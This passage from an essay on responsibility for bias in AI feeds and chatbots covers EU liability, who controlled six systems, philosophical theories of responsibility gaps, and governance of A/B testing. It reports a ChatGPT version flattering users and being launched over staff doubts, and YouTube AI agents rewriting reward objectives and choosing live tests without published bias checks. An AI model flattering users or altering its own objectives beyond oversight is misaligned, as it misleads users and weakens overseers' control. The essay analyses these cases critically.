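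The Digital Services Act required the company to assess the update before launch only if the update was likely to have a critical effect on the risks. If the company treated the new weight as routine and made its annual assessment in January, the fault could continue for four months. The Commission could then fine the company for a poor assessment without proving that the feed had made anyone ill.

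The student has the only plausible claim under the Product Liability Directive. The fault appeared after the network's release, but the company could not use that as a defence because it launched the update and still controlled the software. The result would be the same if an AI agent had written the update, or if weekly retraining alone had caused the fault. The company would do better to argue that the dieting posts are information and that the eating disorder had other causes. The student could ask for the records of the A/B test, which might show whether anyone had measured what the extra comments were about.

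The time limit for suing depends on whether the update was a substantial modification. If it was an ordinary change, the student normally has until January 2038, ten years after the network's release, and must also sue within three years of learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable. If the update was a substantial modification, the ten years start again in September 2029. Withdrawing the update would not by itself prove that it was defective, so the company would have no legal reason to leave the fault in place while waiting for a claim.

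## Who had control in each case, and who is responsible for the fault

People control a system when they can set its objective, foresee its behaviour, stop a change and reverse it. These abilities often belong to different people, so the table lists most of them separately for the six systems described earlier. It lists who saw evidence of bias instead of who could foresee the system's behaviour, because people have to notice a fault before they can correct it.

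| System | Set the objective | Wrote the ranking or model | Chose the version | Saw evidence of bias | Could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's advertising | Meta; advertisers picked from its options | Meta's engineers | Meta | Outside auditors; advertisers saw gender figures | Meta |
| Facebook's News Feed | Senior managers | Many separate teams | Teams, with executives settling disputes | The company's own researchers | Senior managers |
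| X's feed | X's management | X's engineers | X | Academics | X, except for the accounts people had followed |
| Rebuilt feeds | Researchers | Researchers and competition entrants | Researchers, who assigned versions at random | Researchers | Researchers |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI's engineers, using user ratings | OpenAI's managers | The Model Behavior team, then users | OpenAI |
| YouTube | Engineers chose the metrics; AI agents changed the reward | Agents and engineers | Agents chose live tests; engineers reviewed results | Nobody, as far as published accounts show | YouTube's engineers |

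In all five commercial cases, the company had the final say over the objective and could restore an earlier version, and users could do neither. The cases differ most in who knew about the bias. Facebook's own researchers told managers about it, while most of the public evidence about Meta's advertising and X's feed came from outsiders. At OpenAI, the staff with the clearest doubts could not block the launch. YouTube has published no measurement of bias in the recommendations that result from its agents' changes, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone there has checked for it.

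The researchers who rebuilt feeds had full authority over them and measured hostility from the start, yet the results still surprised them. The redesigned Bluesky feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although its formula rewarded such posts. So someone can have full authority over a system and still fail to foresee what it does. Reversing a change also doesn't undo all of its effects. X cannot undo the follows its ranking prompted, and Meta cannot reopen a job vacancy that a woman never saw.

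### Does learning leave nobody to blame?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The premise is that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect, so control passes from the maker to the operator. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so no manual can fully describe it. Its maker gives up part of the control to the environment, and neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do. Matthias adds that society cannot do without such machines, and that they must make mistakes because they learn by trial and error.

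In one example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this wait. Likewise, nobody can predict what a ranking model will show a particular person, because it keeps learning from millions of users.

In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the argument that the manufacturer can predict how lifts behave on average, because an average doesn't rule out a particular error. That is reasonable when one executive is stranded in a lift, but not for bias, which consists of averages. Suppose a feed shows a million posts, each with a 12 percent chance of being hostile. Nobody can predict which user will see which post, but if the chances are independent, the number of hostile posts will almost certainly fall between 119,000 and 121,000. A company that knows the 12 percent figure knows about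 the fault, even if it can't explain any individual ranking.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that companies and bureaucracies could cause harm without anyone being to blame long before machine learning. They also separate blame from three other kinds of responsibility: a duty to explain one's reasons to other people, a public body's duty to explain its decisions, and an active duty to prevent harm. An engineer who could not have foreseen a fault may not deserve blame for it but can still have a duty to explain and repair it. Matthias has since put more stress on corporate power, and The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

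According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that people are responsible for harms we can trace to them, and that when we can't trace a harm to anyone, it is a mistake to demand a culprit because nobody would be fitting to blame. He may be right about blame, but his argument doesn't help someone who lost a chance at a job and wants the system corrected. In all the commercial cases, a company chose the objective and can correct the fault, so a complete gap is rare.

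### Many hands and one score

Another reason no one is identified as responsible is the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell whose mistake caused it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, extends it to machine learning. Separate groups choose the data, define the task, pick the model and monitor the result, often using components that other companies built. A bias can enter at any of these stages and grow at a later one.

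Facebook's News Feed, where many teams' changes fed into one score, fits this account best. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes a further difficulty with trained models, which combine so many people's work that the model itself tends to get the blame. The usual worry about automation is the reverse, that a human operator with little control will be blamed for a machine's failure. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone".

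People who share responsibility for a harm are still responsible for it. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* argues that responsibility can follow from any control or influence over the events that led to a harm, so several people can be responsible at once. Cooper and colleagues themselves regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. The number of people involved may excuse an engineer who adjusted one weight and could not see the others, but it is a poor excuse for the managers who divided up the work, chose the shared metric and settled the disputes. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes responsibility gaps to the way organisations delegate, not to complexity.

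### Human control that means something

Theories of meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons, try to specify what people must keep control of. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) work from two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and not to humidity. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both how it works and its moral significance. They add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

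A feed that ranks only by predicted replies fails the tracking condition, because it ranks a condolence and an insult equally if it predicts the same number of replies to each. OpenAI's case partly met the tracing condition, since the Model Behavior team noticed the model's flattery. But the team lacked the authority to block the launch, so most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who had that authority.

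Critics call the concept ill-defined, and the table suggests why. A feed that increases replies does respond to the reasons of a manager who wants replies, so the theory needs a rule for whose reasons count. Users' stated wishes do not settle this, since ranking by those wishes on Twitter hid posts by political opponents. The theory is more useful for diagnosis, because it can distinguish a company where nobody understood the fault from one where somebody understood it but had no power to act, and these need different remedies.

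### Starting a system and failing to stop it

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that whoever starts an AI system keeps control of it, however independently it then behaves. Calderonio imagines a factory that builds cars without human help once someone presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car around it. Calderonio assumes that the robots are still carrying out an instruction, because they cannot act until someone activates them and cannot then refuse. The person who pressed the button chose to start the factory and could foresee that it might make errors.

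Yet Calderonio concedes that full blame for the redesigned car "may be too much", because the person could neither foresee nor control the change. The argument also gives odd results for the six systems. A feed ranks posts when a user opens the app, so the user would count as the person who pressed the button. At YouTube, the agent that proposes changes is scheduled to run every five minutes, and whoever started it may have since changed jobs. Anyone can foresee that a machine might make errors, so foreseeing this doesn't distinguish a careful launch from a careless one.

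Who can stop a system is a better guide to responsibility than who started it. A company's managers can turn off a ranking system at any time, based on what the company has learned by then, while users can only stop using the app themselves. This also applies to systems that have run for years, because managers who learn of a fault and leave the system running are making a new decision to keep it.

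### Judging where a system can go

Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, proposes judging a system by every state it could reach rather than by its individual steps. By this standard, a system is responsible only if no sequence of permitted steps leads to an unacceptable state. The premise is that the harm from feedback loops accumulates, even when a platform has good reasons for every step.

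Suppose 10 percent of the posts in a feed are hostile, and the company considers 15 percent unacceptable. Its guardrail lets each launch raise the share by up to one percentage point above the current version. Five permitted launches could take the feed to 15 percent, so the system fails Basir's test as soon as the company adopts the guardrail, even if the share never rises.

Basir represents such systems as Petri nets, diagrams in which an action can happen only by using up tokens. If the company issued three tokens, and a launch had to use one to raise the share by up to a percentage point, launches could never raise the share above 13 percent. Retraining between launches still could, unless it had to use the same tokens.

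This approach handles gradual drift better than the other theories. If ten teams each add half a point of hostility without breaking the guardrail, whoever wrote the guardrail still allowed the total. The approach also suits AI agents that launch many small changes, because a reviewer can examine the rule even when there are too many changes to examine one by one.

As a definition of responsibility, though, it is too strict. Almost any feed could become hostile if its users did, so hardly any useful system would pass. A guarantee also covers only what the diagram includes, and somebody has to decide which states are unacceptable. Basir's claim that a system that can reach a bad state will eventually do so holds only if time is unlimited and the chance does not dwindle. If each of 100 launches has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 1 percent. Companies could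 still ask where a launch rule might lead after fifty launches.

### Why later rounds make a fault easier to foresee

Matthias is right that control over details weakens as a system keeps learning. After twenty launches and months of retraining, the people who designed the first version may have left, and nobody can fully explain why one post outranks another. But each round of changes also produces evidence about the previous one, including test results, complaints and a record of what people saw.

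To foresee a fault, a manager needs to know what kind of harm is likely and roughly how likely it is, not which post will cause it. Evidence from earlier versions improves that knowledge, and the manager can still stop the system. A manager who approves the twentieth version therefore has less excuse for a continuing bias than the one who approved the first.

The case against Facebook's managers over the anger emoji is much stronger for 2019 than for 2017. When the company gave emoji reactions extra weight in 2017, it had little evidence of harm beyond an employee's warning. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were especially common on harmful posts, yet the company kept the extra weight that year. OpenAI had less time to learn, but the version of its model released in late March 2025 was already sycophantic, so evidence of the fault was available before the April launch.

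Evidence accumulates only if the company compares each version with a fixed reference. If it always compares against the latest baseline, it can run the same number of tests and learn much less, because it may miss the gradual drift described in the earlier model of choosing between versions.

The argument has other limits. Evidence about one version may not apply to the next, especially after a change as large as X's move to Phoenix. New managers may never see what their predecessors learned. Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. Some OpenAI testers described the April version as "slightly off", which could have meant many things. The argument is strongest when the objective stays the same, because training a new model to raise the same metric still rewards promoting whatever raised it before.

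### When failing to measure is negligent

If people were responsible only for bias they knew about, a company would be safer not measuring it. Journalists could quote Facebook's research on angry reactions, for example, only because Facebook had done it. Managers must therefore also be responsible for what they should have found out, as they are under the law of negligence.

Cooper and colleagues observe that programmers have long treated bugs as inevitable, but that an error can come to count as careless once better tools make it avoidable. Machine learning can also make errors easier to excuse, because developers can present them as a natural part of a statistical method. That excuse is weak for a persistent skew against one group, since random errors would not keep harming the same people.

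A company is negligent if it fails to measure a harm when people in the field already know about that kind of harm, a workable test exists at reasonable cost, and the company could act on the result. Suppose a company samples 5,000 posts from each of two versions of its feed and pays raters 20 cents a post. The comparison costs $2,000 and would detect a rise in the share of hostile posts from 10 to 12 percent about nine times out of ten. A large platform could easily afford this for every launch. Testing 100,000 experiments a year this way would cost $200 million, so it would be unreasonable to demand it for every minor one.

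On the public evidence, OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy meets these conditions most clearly, because its staff knew of the danger and a competitor already had a test. Google had a better excuse in 2012, before Sweeney's study showed how unevenly arrest advertisements appeared. X's code from 2025 could label and count political posts, but nobody outside the company knows whether X switched this on. A company may also have good reasons to be cautious about measuring racial bias, which requires data or estimates about race, but it should still measure it, using small samples and strict privacy rules.

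Sometimes nobody could reasonably have known about a fault. The bug that disrupted Facebook's demotions dated from 2019 and had no noticeable effect for about two years. If the engineers who wrote the code had tested it properly, they would not deserve blame for what happened in 2021. Matthias notes that society often shares the cost of such accidents, for example through insurance or taxes. But Facebook's users did not agree to take these risks, and the company earned the profits, so it is fairer for the company to pay for repairs. Once somebody notices the fault, the company can no longer claim ignorance and is responsible for how quickly it acts and what it tells the people affected.

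### How much responsibility do users have?

Users have some influence because their reactions supply the data. A person who writes an insult is responsible for it, as is a political party for the attacks it makes to get attention. But neither decided that a ranking should show insults to millions of strangers. Someone who only clicks is even less responsible, because they can't see what the model will learn from the click and couldn't change the result by abstaining.

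Holding users responsible might encourage them to be careful and to demand safer products. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, reply that companies use user responsibility to avoid fixing their designs. For example, ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes leaves the checking to users, while the system keeps its confident tone. They accept that some users, such as lawyers who cite cases a chatbot has invented, have professional duties. They also claim that attention to individual behaviour crowds out political action, but their evidence comes mainly from studies of the climate debate, so this is less certain for AI.

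Advertisers bear more of the responsibility than people scrolling through a feed. If an employer chooses clicks as the objective and sees the audience become 80 percent male, it can respond, so it is partly responsible if it leaves the advertisement running. Meta is still responsible too, because the employer can't change Meta's predictions.

### What experimenters owe the people they test

Companies running A/B tests seldom have to get ethical approval and informed consent, as universities usually must before they experiment on people. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) applies four principles from medical ethics to these tests: respect people's choices, treat them fairly, avoid harming them and try to benefit them.

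The main example is an experiment that Facebook published in 2014. For a week, the company showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to test whether emotions spread through the feed. People who saw fewer positive posts used 0.1 percent fewer positive words in their own posts. The effect was tiny, but the participants did not know they were in an experiment and could not opt out. Facebook relied on their acceptance of its terms of service for consent.

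Polonioli and colleagues consider consent especially important for changes to a ranking model, because users can't notice these changes the way they can notice a new button. They also distinguish tests that adjust an existing objective from tests that introduce a different one, whose effects on people may be less predictable. On this view, YouTube's tests of agent-written rewards would deserve more scrutiny than its tests of a faster training method.

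They call any A/B test that amplifies biased behaviour unethical. Taken literally, this is a problem because a company often can't discover that a version amplifies bias without testing it, and launching it untested would expose everyone. A more workable rule would forbid tests that the company expects to amplify bias, and require it to stop a test once evidence of this appears.

Their advice to exclude vulnerable people from experiments has a similar problem. If a company leaves teenagers out of a test and then launches the winning version to everyone, teenagers get a version that nobody has tested on teenagers. Excluding them makes sense only if the company also delays the launch for them or studies the effect on them separately, with consent and closer supervision.

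Polonioli and colleagues also recommend ethical review boards that include both company staff and outsiders. An internal board has a conflict of interest, and Facebook's internal board had approved the emotion experiment. Outside boards can take too long for commercial tests. Spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 experiments a year would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine full-time staff, so a large platform could briefly check every test and reserve full review for those that carry more than minimal risk, such as changes to what teenagers see.

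### Whom people blame

Philosophers disagree about who deserves blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three online studies that measured whom people blame, with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 Americans read about an AI system that rejected a woman called Taylor for a programming job. In different versions, the rejection came with no reason, or the reason given was her lack of experience or that she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the hiring company each deserved, from 0 to 6.

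Participants blamed the developer and the company more when the reason for the decision was sexist, but their blame of the AI did not change significantly. Giving experience as the reason did not change how much they blamed any of the three. They also rated the AI's duty to get the decision right lower, at an average of 2.7, compared with 4.1 for the developer and 4.0 for the company.

In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital's AI system that gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. The sexist explanation most affected blame for the developer, while the patient's death most affected blame for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may match blame to control, since developers influence how a system decides and organisations choose whether to use it. Across the studies, blame for the AI itself depended mostly on whether participants thought it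 made sense to blame a machine.

These results suggest that people readily blame several parties at once, which fits the idea of overlapping responsibility better than the idea of a responsibility gap. But people may be wrong about who deserves blame. The results also may not apply to biased feeds, because the stories described one identifiable victim and an openly sexist decision, whereas a biased feed affects many people slightly and without a stated reason. The participants judged whole organisations, so the studies don't show whether the public would blame a company's engineers, its managers or its chief executive.

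### Who should hold which powers

A company can prevent much of the confusion by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes a named owner for each task, such as detecting harm and keeping records of decisions. In a feed company, one senior person could own the engagement metric, including its side effects, and another could own the measures of bias. The second person would need the authority to block a launch. Without that authority, they could be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent, as the Model Behavior team might have been if OpenAI had made it answerable for flattery.

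Each launch also needs a record. Polonioli and colleagues suggest an "A/B Test Card", a short document based on 15 questions about a test's purpose, risks, consent and plans for stopping it. To cover bias, the record should also include who approved the version, how it changed the mix of content and any objections from staff. Managers could then not claim that they never received a warning. Companies may resist because a court can demand such records, but a full record also protects a manager who took reasonable care.

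The guardrails for bias need a fixed reference. They also need separate results for different groups of users, because an average can hide a harm to 2 percent of users. The company should decide before a test what result would stop it, because a team that has spent months on a version will find reasons to excuse a bad number.

A company can measure the combined effect of many launches by keeping some users on old versions. On a platform with 100 million users, 1 percent would be a million people, enough to detect small differences. But the group's ranking model needs separate training data, and it is unfair to keep people on a version the company knows is worse. The company could move people out of the group after a set period and give everyone urgent safety fixes. It could also rank today's posts with last year's model without showing anyone the result, which would reveal changes in the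 content but not in how people react to it.

Finally, somebody whose pay does not depend on engagement should be able to order a rollback without waiting for the team that made the change. This person needs an older version that has passed the same bias tests, because OpenAI's rollback restored a model that also flattered users. Where AI agents run the experiments, a company could let them stop a test but require a person to approve any expansion. The company usually loses only a few days of a small gain if an agent stops a test by mistake, but a mistaken launch could reach every user before anyone checks what it promotes.
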